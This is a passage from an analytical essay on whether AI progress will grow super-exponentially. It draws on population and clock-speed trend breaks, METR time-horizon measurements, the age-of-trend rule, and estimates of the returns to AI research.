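The growth rate is then $aN^{1/k}$, which rises with $N$. The solution is

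$$N(t) = \frac{K}{(t_0 - t)^k},$$

which reaches infinity at $t_0$. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and got $K = 1.79 \times 10^{11}$, $k = 0.99$ and $t_0 = 2026.87$, give or take 5.5 years. The typical error was about 7%. With $k$ so close to 1, each doubling uses up half of the time left before $t_0$, so it takes half as long as the doubling before it.

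The date also seemed to become more certain as data accumulated. The three calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster did not believe in a literal infinity and used the equation to get attention. But we can still check the figures the formula gives for earlier years.

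| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1.9 billion | 2 billion |
| 1974 | 3.6 billion | 4 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion |
| 2015 | 16 billion | 7.5 billion |
| 2020 | 29 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 2025 | 131 billion | 8.2 billion |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.33 billion |

The actual figures up to 1987 come from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), and those for 2015 to 2025 come from the United Nations data in StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World*. The last figure is interpolated between the UN projections for July 2026 and January 2027 in StatisticsTimes' *World Population*.

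For about three decades the forecast looked excellent. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) credits it with beating most demographers through the 1970s and 1980s, and dates the failure to around 1993, when the population began to fall behind. (Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has it still ahead in 1994.)

The growth rate had peaked much earlier, at 2.3% a year in 1963, only three years after the forecast, and has since fallen to 0.9%, according to Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023). But the population stayed above the curve for another 30 years, so anyone who checked only the level would have missed the break for decades. It stayed above because it was already ahead and had been growing faster than the formula required. Between 1974 and 1987 it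 grew by about 1.7% a year and the formula by 2.2%, so the lead was shrinking. Yet Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a 1987 article of his called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

Population growth slowed because of the demographic transition. For most of history, high child mortality cancelled out high birth rates. Growth accelerated when better food, sanitation and medicine let far more children survive, then slowed as families had fewer children. Death rates can fall only so far, so the acceleration came from a change that could happen only once. Dean Spears, an economic demographer, told Popular Science that specialists understood this in 1960. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, adds that nobody then knew growth was so close to its peak.

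Von Foerster was right that technology would keep feeding people. His feedback loop failed because people with better lives did not go on having more surviving children. Under his formula, the population would have doubled twice between 1960 and about 2010, reaching 11 billion. The UN now expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion late this century.

The hyperbola therefore predicted the population level well for 30 years but described the mechanism very badly. Arguments for super-exponential AI progress often rest on a similar loop, in which better AI speeds up the research that makes AI better. The population case shows that we can't infer from a close fit, even one over 2,000 years, whether every link in such a loop will hold, though it doesn't show that the AI loop will fail.

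### Breaks in technology

Growth in processor clock speeds slowed sharply in the mid-2000s. Intel's Pentium ran at 66 megahertz in 1993 and its Pentium 4 at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, which is roughly a doubling every two years. If speeds had kept doubling every two years, they would have reached about 3,900 gigahertz by 2024, but Intel's fastest desktop chip that year peaked at 6.2 gigahertz.

Processor clock speeds stalled at about 2005 because of heat. For decades, smaller transistors had needed less voltage, so engineers could run them faster without making the chip hotter. Then they could no longer lower the voltage much, because very small transistors leak current even when off. Manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip, and they used them to put several processors side by side. Computing power therefore kept growing for work that can be split into parallel parts, including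 training neural networks. Someone who measured computing progress by clock speed would have wrongly concluded that progress had ended.

The computing power used to train AI systems began to grow much faster around 2010. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues studied 123 notable systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months, roughly as fast as hardware improved. It then doubled about every six months, because researchers moved neural networks onto graphics chips and companies began to spend far more on training. Over ten years, the old rate gives a 64-fold increase and the new one a millionfold increase.

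An upward break can also lead forecasters to expect too much. OpenAI's first estimate, published in 2018, was that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Using more systems and more years, Sevilla and colleagues estimated a doubling time of nearly six months. Over five years, the faster rate would give about 200 times as much compute as the slower one. Training compute settled into a steeper exponential after 2010, but its doubling time did not keep shrinking.

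AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden advances more systematically in a 2020 survey of 37 technological trends. It measured each advance by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. It found ten events that were clearly equal to more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The ten included the atomic bomb and the *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship so large that nobody built a bigger one for about 40 years.

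We can't turn AI Impacts' count of ten jumps in 37 trends into a probability that a given trend will break. AI Impacts chose many of the trends because somebody had suggested that they contained a jump, so the count overstates how common jumps are. It also counted jumps in level, which need not change the growth rate afterwards. The *Great Eastern*, for example, raised the record for ship size by centuries' worth of progress, and then the record stopped rising.

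### What changed in 2024

People usually attribute the faster AI progress since 2024 to reasoning models. Until then, companies improved language models mostly by pretraining bigger models on more text, which means training them to predict the next word. These models answered straight away, and a mistake early in a long answer often spoiled the rest.

In 2024 companies began to train models with much more reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a program marks each one, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. Models trained this way learn to work at length, check their work and abandon an approach that isn't working. They also tend to do better when they reason for longer, which gives companies a second way to improve answers, in addition to training.

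OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a qualifying round for the US mathematical olympiad, while o1, its first reasoning model, solved 74%. Both had one attempt at each problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained an existing model by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate, and the model's score on the same examination rose from 15.6% to 71%. This is a cleaner comparison than OpenAI's because the underlying model stayed the same.

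Reasoning models probably account for much of the break, though nobody has measured how much. The timing doesn't quite match, because Epoch AI's two straight lines meet in April 2024 and OpenAI didn't release its preview of o1 until September. If the real change was a sudden rise, fitting two lines can put the bend too early, because the steeper line has to start climbing before the rise to meet the points after it. But other improvements in training may also have helped before September.

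Whether the faster growth lasts depends partly on where the computing power came from. As discussed in the previous section, Hilton argues that reinforcement learning grew quickly because it started small. Suppose it begins at 1% of a company's training compute and grows tenfold every six months, while the total grows fourfold a year. Reinforcement learning would use the whole budget after 17 months. From then on it could grow at most fourfold a year, compared with a hundredfold before. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a boost that looks like a new growth rate can run out within two years.

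If it does run out, the gains already made will remain, and the 2024 break will turn out to have been close to a one-off jump, spread over a couple of years. Forecasts depend heavily on which slope continues. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, two years at the ECI's slope since 2024 corresponds to about six doublings of the time horizon, or 64-fold growth, compared with about 3.2 doublings, or ninefold growth, at its slope before 2024.

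People who expect the gain to last think reinforcement learning has much further to go. Companies can extend it from mathematics and code to other kinds of work, and they can use today's models to write and mark the exercises for the next ones. Their strongest evidence is that the ECI frontier had not slowed by September 2026, two years after the o1 preview. On the illustrative numbers above, a temporary boost would have ended early in 2026. A slower build-up would move that date into 2027, so the boost could still be temporary, though the case for that is weaker than it was.

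### The age of a trend as a guide

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander grants that every exponential must flatten eventually, but objects that knowing this doesn't help us predict when. He suggests that people who don't trust anyone's model of AI progress, and know nothing else about a trend, should expect it to continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

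The reasoning assumes that we come across the trend at a random moment in its life. If its age is $A$ and its total lifetime will be $L$, then $A/L$, the share of its life that has passed, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least another $t$ years if $L$ is greater than $A+t$, which is the same as $A/L$ being less than $A/(A+t)$. So

$$P(\text{trend lasts another } t \text{ years}) = \frac{A}{A+t}.$$

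The probability is one half when $t = A$, so the median remaining life equals the present age. Alexander writes that the trend should continue that long "on average", but the average under this formula is infinite. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old and gives it a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting two more years under the formula.

An obvious objection is that the answer depends on the starting date. Alexander admits that 2019 is somewhat arbitrary.

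| Trend starts with | Age | Lasts 1 more year | 2 more years | 5 more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 break | 2.5 years | 71% | 56% | 33% |
| The "scaling era" of 2019 | 7 years | 88% | 78% | 58% |
| The rise in training compute around 2010 | 16 years | 94% | 89% | 76% |

The choice of the trend's age is less arbitrary once we specify what has to continue. If the claim is that AI will keep improving rapidly, seven years is a reasonable age. If a forecast assumes that the time horizon will keep doubling every four months, the relevant trend is the one that began in 2024, and its chance of lasting two more years is only 56%. Alexander's wording supports the shorter age, because he counts from the last time the trend changed shape. A forecaster who combines the growth rate since 2024 with the confidence appropriate to a seven-year-old trend overstates how likely that rate is to continue.

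Another weakness of the rule is that we don't come across trends at random moments. People write about a trend when it has become alarming or exciting, which may be close to its end. Von Foerster's trend was 1,960 years old, so the rule gave it a 99.8% chance of lasting three more years, but it didn't last that long. This case is famous because it failed, and one failure selected that way can't refute a rule about probabilities. But population growth was near its peak in 1960, which is also why people were worried about it.

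Alexander's own examples have the opposite bias. He lists UN forecasts that falling birth rates would soon level off, official forecasts that solar power would stop accelerating, and the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data. All of these put the bend in the trend too early. It would be just as easy to list forecasts that put it too late, such as the 1960 forecast and those for clock speeds.

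For super-exponential trends, the rule gives different odds depending on whether we measure a trend's age in years or in doublings, and it doesn't specify which to use. Alexander doesn't discuss this difficulty. The choice makes no difference for an exponential, since each doubling takes the same time. But by von Foerster's hyperbolic formula, the population had doubled about five times between the time of Christ and 1960, and the next two doublings would take 50 years. The trend had a 98% chance of lasting that long if we count in years, but a 5/7, or 71%, chance if we count in doublings.

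Knowledge of a trend's causes should override the rule, and Alexander agrees. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it can forecast the epidemic without knowing its age. Engineers could see that heat would limit clock speeds, and demographers could see that child mortality could not fall below zero. For AI, we know a fair amount about how quickly companies can build data centres and what they cost, but much less about how long researchers will keep finding new training methods as the old ones stop yielding gains. The rule is most useful for predicting the progress of this research, because we have little other evidence about it. It is a poor reason to ignore the physical and financial limits, which a later section covers.

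### Breaks in both directions

The formula $A/(A+t)$ doesn't indicate which way a trend will break, and the cases here broke in both directions. Population and clock speeds broke downwards, while training compute and the AI capability measures broke upwards. People who expect a slowdown and people who expect an explosion can therefore both find support in past breaks, and both often cite them. A two-year forecast from any single curve, exponential or super-exponential, should have a wider range on both sides than its fitted error suggests.

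The range is lopsided when measured in task size. Suppose a horizon doubles every four months and the trend breaks one year into a two-year forecast. Without the break, the horizon would grow 64-fold. It would grow 23-fold if the doubling time lengthened to eight months, and 512-fold if it shortened to two. A forecaster who ignored the break would be too high by a factor of almost three in the first case and too low by a factor of eight in the second.

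We would also notice either break late. If the doubling time went from four months to eight, the horizon eight months later would be half of what the old trend predicts, and a factor of two is within the error of a single METR measurement. Comparing many models would help, but the population case shows that it is better to watch the growth rate than the level. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend tracking several indicators in real time with systems that can detect discontinuities as well as extend trends. They think annual assessments would be too slow if the most important capabilities arrive in the late 2020s.

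### When successive S-curves add up to super-exponential growth

A long trend can consist of many short ones. Alexander gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine, from propellers to turbojets and beyond. Each generation improved until it neared its limit, and then a better one replaced it. The last generation reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and that record still stands because nobody has had enough reason to pay for a successor.

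AI may be progressing in the same way, first through larger pretrained models, then through reinforcement learning, then perhaps through something else. Each new technique would produce an upward break, but a run of such breaks is often exponential rather than super-exponential. Suppose a new technique arrives every 12 months and each multiplies the time horizon by eight before it is exhausted. That is three doublings a year, or one every four months on average, for as long as new techniques keep arriving. Growth would speed up and slow down within each year, but the long-run trend would be exponential.

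Growth is super-exponential only if the techniques arrive at shorter and shorter intervals or bring larger and larger gains. If each interval were 10% shorter than the last, the first five techniques would take 49 months instead of 60, and the average doubling time would fall to 2.6 months by the fifth. We therefore need to know whether the growth rate, averaged over each full interval, rises from one technique to the next, and not just how many upward breaks there have been.

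Economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes two million years of world output as three exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry, each more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. Over the whole period the curve looks much like a hyperbola, but growth is exponential for very long stretches and then changes within a comparatively short time. Hanson thought the pattern weakly suggested another such change within a century, and two transitions could hardly support a stronger conclusion.

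The two descriptions lead to different forecasts for the next two years even if they agree about the next fifty. If growth is hyperbolic, the doubling time is already shrinking, but if growth speeds up through successive breaks, the doubling time stays the same until the next break, which may or may not come before the end of 2028. The public AI measures show one clear upward break, in 2024, and a roughly steady rate since. Anthropic reports another upward break in 2025 on its own version of the ECI. If that break holds up and the growth rate stays higher afterward, it would be the first sign of a series of breaks, each to a faster rate.

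## Must the time horizon grow super-exponentially as AI nears human ability?

If AI systems eventually match people at tasks of every length, an exponential curve may not fit the whole path of the time horizon. That would hold even if AI never helped with AI research and no new technique caused another trend break. AI 2027 relies on this argument more than on the shape of past data. The argument is fairly strong for the long run, but it gives little support to any particular forecast for 2027 or 2028.

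### The infinite-horizon argument

Kwa and colleagues included a short version in their original paper on the time horizon. It has three premises:

1. If an AI system succeeds at least half the time at every task that experts can do, however long, its 50% horizon is infinite.
2. A quantity that grows exponentially is finite at every date.
3. Such a system will arrive at some finite date.

If all three are true, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. A system with an infinite horizon could complete tasks that take people arbitrarily long, but it would not be all-powerful.

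The second premise is arithmetic. The third can't come from METR's chart, and without independent support for it, someone could instead argue that growth will stay exponential and so a system with an infinite horizon will never arrive. The argument also doesn't give everyone a reason to expect powerful AI sooner. For someone who already thought that a one-month horizon would be enough to transform AI research, an infinite horizon is only a later milestone.

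The horizon could also grow exponentially until the last day and then jump to infinity. Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, finds this unlikely. In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *50*, he says he expects success rates on the longest tasks to rise gradually, flattening the curve that METR fits to each system's results.

In METR's formula, a flatter curve means a smaller $\beta$. Suppose a system always passes 99.5% of one-minute tasks, which means odds of 199 to 1. Its 50% horizon in minutes is then $199^{1/\beta}$.

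| $\beta$ | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 hours |
| 0.6 | 113 hours |
| 0.4 | 4.7 working years |
| 0.2 | 2.6 million working years |
| 0 | infinite |

The steps in $\beta$ are equal, but the horizon grows 9-fold, then 82-fold, then more than 500,000-fold. When $\beta$ reaches zero, the system passes 99.5% of tasks of every length. Steady improvement on long tasks could make the horizon infinite without any sudden leap in ability. Lifland says the curve of success rate against task length does not seem to have started flattening.

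Odd data can also produce huge horizons. The horizon in the title of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* equals 3.7 million working years. In the discussion, a sceptic suspected that it came from surprisingly poor results on some much shorter tasks. Such results also flatten a fitted curve.

### Do people have an infinite horizon?

An AI system could match people without passing half of all tasks at every length, because people fail at long projects too. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* notes that the people METR tested succeeded at about 50% of tasks that take an hour and a half, and at more than 20% of those that take 12 hours. Their 50% time horizon was therefore about an hour and a half, an eighth of what METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6. This doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.6 is better than an engineer at long projects, because METR's participants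 often failed for irrelevant reasons and had weak incentives to finish long tasks.

METR avoids part of this problem by timing only successful attempts, but this creates a different problem for very long tasks. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem after about seven years of work, so by METR's rule it is a seven-year task, although other mathematicians had failed at it for more than 300 years. A system with a 50% horizon of ten working years would succeed at half the projects that took ten years for the people who completed them. Most people who try such projects may never complete them, so the system could be better than people at everything while its horizon was still finite. Exponential growth can reach a finite horizon. Ten working years is about ten doublings from 16 hours, which would take three and a half years at four months per doubling.

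In the AXRP interview, the host Daniel Filan gives a smaller example. Suppose only one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task, and that person takes an hour. An AI system that succeeds 30% of the time is far better than almost everyone, but METR's method would put its 50% horizon on such tasks below one hour. Lifland agrees this is unintuitive. He would prefer to pick a typical person for the task and assume they will finish eventually, because with unlimited time they could try every strategy.

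Counting failed human attempts could make the measured time horizon grow faster without any change in the AI systems. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) treats tasks as harder when fewer people succeed at them. As a rough illustration, we can divide the time a successful attempt takes by the share of attempts that succeed. A 10-hour task at which half of people succeed becomes a 20-hour task, and a 1,000-hour task at which 5% succeed becomes a 20,000-hour task. If people fail more often at longer tasks, this adjustment lengthens those tasks proportionally more, so the horizon would grow faster at the upper end of the scale.

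Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, avoids the problem by defining the horizon relative to people. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he suggests that a model has a horizon of $X$ if you would do better to hire a person for coding tasks much longer than $X$, and better to use the model for tasks much shorter than $X$. A system that beats people at every length then has an infinite horizon by definition. But this relative horizon can behave very differently from METR's, as some invented success rates show:

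| Task length | People | AI system | Its successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| One month | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| One year | 30% | 20% | 35% |

Both AI systems have a 50% horizon of between a month and a year. The first system's relative horizon is also in that range, but its successor beats people at all three task lengths. If the successor also beats people at all longer tasks, its relative horizon is infinite, even though its 50% horizon is hardly longer than the first system's.

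The infinite-horizon argument is therefore sound for the relative horizon, but forecasters extrapolate METR's trend, which uses a fixed success rate. They can't combine the infinite horizon from one definition with the four-month doubling time from the other unless they show that the two horizons move together. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares AI systems with people's actual success rates, and estimates that AI will reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027. This estimate is very uncertain, partly because it depends on the same weak data about human failures.

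### Do later doublings need fewer new skills?

Soon after METR published its paper in 2025, Kokotajlo offered a different reason to expect acceleration. If an AI system can do tasks only up to a certain length, it must lack some skill that only longer tasks require. He thinks most skills matter for short tasks too. Someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year project, while going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may take many. If AI systems gain skills at a constant rate, later doublings of the time horizon should therefore come faster.

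Suppose the next doubling of the time horizon needs 100 new skills and AI systems gain 25 a month, so it takes four months. If each later doubling needs 10% fewer skills than the one before, all the remaining doublings together need 1,000 skills, and the horizon reaches infinity after 40 months. This happens only if the total number of skills needed is finite, which super-exponential growth alone doesn't guarantee.

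Lifland has a similar intuition. He thinks going from 100-year to 500-year tasks would be easier than going from one-minute to five-minute tasks, though he admits he has had trouble stating this rigorously. The skills that matter most for long work, such as planning and noticing mistakes, help at many steps of many kinds of projects. Improving one of these skills could therefore extend the horizon a lot.

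Still, long projects may need skills that short tasks hardly test. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, and compares them to work that a new employee or freelancer could do with little background. Most projects that take months require people to work together, learn as they go and decide what a vague goal means. METR points out that the meaning of a three-year horizon is unclear. A system with that horizon might replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might do the whole job alone.

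If these skills start to matter for tasks that take between one week and one year, the doublings in that range could be harder than the earlier ones. In METR's November 2026 update, models did worse on tasks that called for judgment, which supports this worry. Kokotajlo himself thinks current methods are most likely to fall short at learning on the job and learning from few examples. But he thinks AI systems might automate most AI research without these abilities, by keeping large files of notes and by retraining regularly on what many copies have learned.

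Experience with people may lead us to underestimate the step from week-long to year-long tasks. Employers often judge from a week's trial whether someone can do a job for years, and this works reasonably well because people who do well for a week tend to do well for longer. AI systems already pass many work tests and exams but can't do most of the jobs for which these tests are meant to predict performance. Short-task and long-task skills are therefore less closely linked in AI than in people.

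The assumption that AI systems gain skills at a constant rate is also doubtful. Hilton expects exponential growth because long projects are rarer in training data and each one provides feedback less often. If each doubling needs 10% fewer skills than the last but each skill takes 11% longer to learn, the two effects cancel and the doubling time stays at four months.

Long tasks might also be hard for a different reason, which is that they give a system more chances to make a fatal mistake. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a simple model in which a task has $n$ independent steps and the system fails at each with probability $\varepsilon$. The chance of completing the task is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so the 50% horizon is

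$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{0.69}{\varepsilon}.$$

An error rate of 1% gives a horizon of 69 steps, and 0.5% gives 138. Every doubling requires the system to halve its error rate, and no doubling is easier than the last. If the error rate falls exponentially, the horizon grows exponentially. It becomes infinite only if the error rate reaches zero.

In this model, people would have a finite horizon too, but their success rate falls more slowly than a constant error rate predicts. They succeeded 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so their success rate should have dropped to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was above 20%. People may recover from mistakes, which would make long tasks less risky per hour, and if AI systems learned to do the same, later doublings might come more easily. However, a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern,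 because the easy ones keep the success rate up at long durations. We therefore can't tell from the human data whether missing skills or accumulated errors set the limit.

### The chart could bend without capability arriving sooner

Both arguments are about how the time horizon relates to capability. Even if they are right, they may show only that METR's chart will bend upwards, not that AI will gain any particular capability sooner.

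Chess illustrates the difference. A chart of how long a grandmaster would have to think about each move to beat the best chess program would rise for decades. Soon after programs overtook people in the late 1990s, that time would become infinite, because no amount of thinking would be enough any more. A chart of how well the programs played would show steady improvement, with no spike at that point.

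A reader developed this objection in the discussion below *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Better training and more computing power raise an AI system's general capability, which determines both its time horizon and how much it can speed up AI research. A faster rise in the horizon for a given gain in capability would not change when that capability arrives or how much capability it takes to replace human coders.

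Suppose that in the reader's example AI gains one capability level a year, from level 1 in 2026 to level 4 in 2029. A forecaster expects the time horizon to grow exponentially and reach one working year at level 4. She also expects the automated coder, an AI that can replace an AI company's human coders, at that level. Then she becomes convinced that later doublings are easier and that the horizon will reach one working year at level 2.

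If an AI system needs a one-year horizon to replace the coders, she should move her forecast to 2027. If it needs level 4 instead, she should leave the forecast at 2029 and expect the horizon to be far longer than a year by then. If she is unsure which it needs, she might settle on 2028.

One of the AI Futures authors replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence that a system can replace human coders, so it makes sense to set the requirement in terms of the horizon. Their model can also add a gap between reaching that horizon and replacing the coders. The requirement might have been lower if they had based it on how much AI speeds up research. The reader answered that a long horizon is evidence of faster research only because it is evidence of high capability.

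This reply works if we have independent reasons for the required horizon. Someone who has studied what coders do and concluded that a system with a one-year horizon could replace them should expect the automated coder sooner if that horizon arrives sooner. But someone who chose one year because it matched a certain level of capability on the old, exponential curve has to choose again when the curve changes. Kokotajlo partly concedes this in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, where he writes that switching to an exponential would change how he interprets horizon lengths, which leaves the required horizon "kinda up in the air".

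I think the objection weakens the infinite-horizon argument more than the claim about skills. The infinite-horizon argument depends on a measure that becomes infinite when AI overtakes people, as in the chess example. The claim about skills is also about useful work, since it implies that a system that can do week-long projects is close to being able to do year-long ones. If that is true of real projects, AI will be able to do year-long projects sooner than an exponential suggests, whatever happens on METR's chart. But it doesn't follow that capability itself will improve faster.

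Forecasters can avoid the problem by leaving the horizon out. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa instead models the share of AI research that AI can do, because he suspects that the horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine how super-exponential its growth is. Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding, but there are too few good measurements of this to show a trend.

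### A bend at one week or at one year

Even if the horizon must eventually grow super-exponentially, how soon it reaches a given length depends heavily on when that growth starts. Suppose the horizon is 20 hours now, slightly above METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and doubles every four months until then. After that, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the first takes 3.6 months. The table shows how many months it takes to reach each horizon.

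| Horizon | No bend | Bend at one week | Bend at one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One working month (167 hours) | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 27 | 20 | 27 |
| Ten working years | 40 | 26 | 37 |
| A hundred working years | 53 | 30 | 45 |
| Infinite | never | 40 | 63 |

After one year, the horizon is 160 hours with no bend and about 210 hours with a bend at a one-week horizon, a difference well within METR's measurement error. After two years, the figures are 1,280 hours and about 8,300 hours. If the bend comes at a one-year horizon instead, the two-year figure is 1,280 hours, the same as with no bend. Someone who expects the bend that late could fully accept the infinite-horizon argument and still forecast ordinary exponential growth for 2027 and 2028.

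How quickly doubling times would shrink is just as uncertain. If each doubling took 1% less time than the last, growth would be super-exponential, but with a first doubling of four months, the horizon would still take 33 years to reach infinity. One of METR's authors said the team left super-exponential forecasts out of its 2025 paper because they depend so heavily on prior assumptions, such as whether each doubling takes 10% or 20% less time than the last.

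In the AI Futures model, each doubling of the time horizon needs less growth in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data. Whether each doubling also takes less time depends on how fast effective compute grows. Suppose each doubling needs 10% less growth in effective compute, measured on a log scale, but that growth also slows by 10% from one doubling to the next. The horizon would still double every four months, so it would grow exponentially over time.

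Lifland told AXRP that he gives about 90% weight to super-exponential growth in the time horizon, with a wide range for how strong the effect is. In the original AI 2027 model, he had each doubling take 10% less time than the last because that seemed reasonable. For the newer model, he first estimated how hard various increases in task length would be, without checking what his estimates implied for the curve, and then fitted the curve to them. This protects against choosing a curve for the date it gives, but the inputs are still his intuitions. Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could just as legitimately have the horizon become infinite in 2045, and Lifland said that the problem was unavoidable until forecasters agree on a better trend.

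The speed-up of 2024 also leaves the timing unclear. Kokotajlo thinks it could be the start of super-exponential growth but probably isn't, because other benchmarks sped up too, including ones that nobody expects to grow that way. Like Hilton, he thinks the rapid growth of reinforcement learning is a more likely cause. Clearer evidence would be a success curve that flattens because systems get better at the longest tasks, with no new failures on short ones. The much longer tasks in METR's November update should make this easier to test.

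## When would AI that does AI research make progress super-exponential?

If AI systems do AI research, each improvement can speed up the search for the next one. That could make capability itself grow super-exponentially, whereas the arguments in the previous section may only bend the curve on METR's chart. But ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, growth would be super-exponential only if each doubling of research input more than doubled the efficiency of AI software, and published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. People still do part of the research, and a rough calculation from September 2026 suggests the feedback is too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

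### The loop when AI does all the research

Software efficiency, $A$, is the amount of useful AI work that a given set of chips can do. A standard model from the economics of innovation has it grow as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{1-\beta}R^{\lambda},$$

where $R$ is research effort and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how far extra effort pays. It is 1 if twice the effort brings twice the progress, and lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. (It has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in METR's success curves.) Dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate, $cR^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$, which falls as $A$ rises unless effort rises too.

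Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so $R$ rises in proportion to $A$, and

$$\text{growth rate} \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

The growth rate keeps rising if the returns to research, $r = \lambda/\beta$, are above 1. Each doubling then takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before, which is the fraction $d$ from the first section. The table shows the doubling times in months if the first is six.

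| | $\lambda$ = 1, $\beta$ = 0.7 ($r$ = 1.43) | $\lambda = \beta$ ($r$ = 1) | $\lambda$ = 0.7, $\beta$ = 1 ($r$ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 4.9 | 6 | 7.4 |
| Fifth doubling | 2.6 | 6 | 13.8 |
| Tenth doubling | 0.9 | 6 | 39 |
| First ten together | 28 | 60 | 182 |

In the first case, each doubling of efficiency takes about 19% less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity after 32 months. In the third, each doubling takes about 23% more time than the last, so efficiency still rises without limit, but at a falling percentage rate.

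The value of $r$ determines whether growth speeds up, but not how quickly. With $\lambda$ = 0.5 and $\beta$ = 0.35, $r$ is again 1.43, but each doubling takes only 10% less time than the last.

Progress can also be fast when $r$ is below 1. The research group Forethought, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, treats the initial speed-up, when AI takes over the research, as separate from $r$. If software progress became ten times as fast at that point, the ten doublings in the last column would take 18 months, less than the 28 months in the first column. Over two or three years, the size of the initial speed-up could matter more than $r$.

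### Estimates of the returns to research

Nobody can observe $\lambda$ or $\beta$ directly, but their ratio follows from two growth rates. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, effort must have risen just fast enough to make up for harder ideas. That means $\lambda g_R = \beta g_A$, where $g_R$ and $g_A$ are the growth rates of effort and efficiency, so

$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_R}.$$

If efficiency and effort both triple every year, $r$ is 1.

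Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compared efficiency gains in several fields with growth in the number of researchers. The doubling times for efficiency ranged from 25 days, for training systems to play the video game Dota, to 16 months for image recognition. For language models, Forethought chose about six months, a compromise between eight months for training and four months based on the cost of running a model, which also fell because hardware got cheaper and profit margins shrank.

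Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measured effort by the number of published papers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collected the published estimates, including one that Erdil and colleagues made from computer chess. Tadepalli also made a new estimate by dividing the growth in efficiency (about 2.5-fold a year) by the growth in staff at the leading laboratories (about 2.4-fold).

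| Field | Central estimate of $r$ | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several fields | | 1–4 | Forethought, first report |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Forethought, second report |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

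Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The measures of research effort are also poor. A count of papers on language processing misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came to language models from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think that counting such work would probably show slower growth in effort and so a higher $r$. But when they measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power instead, they got an $r$ of about 0.96, half their estimate from papers.

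A LessWrong reader complained that half the inputs to one of the estimates in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* were guesses by five lab employees, and worried that the formal presentation would hide this. Even good data would come from years when research effort grew a few-fold each year. Full automation might multiply that effort by thousands almost at once, and nobody knows whether a formula fitted to the earlier data would still hold.

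### Can more AI researchers make up for scarce compute?

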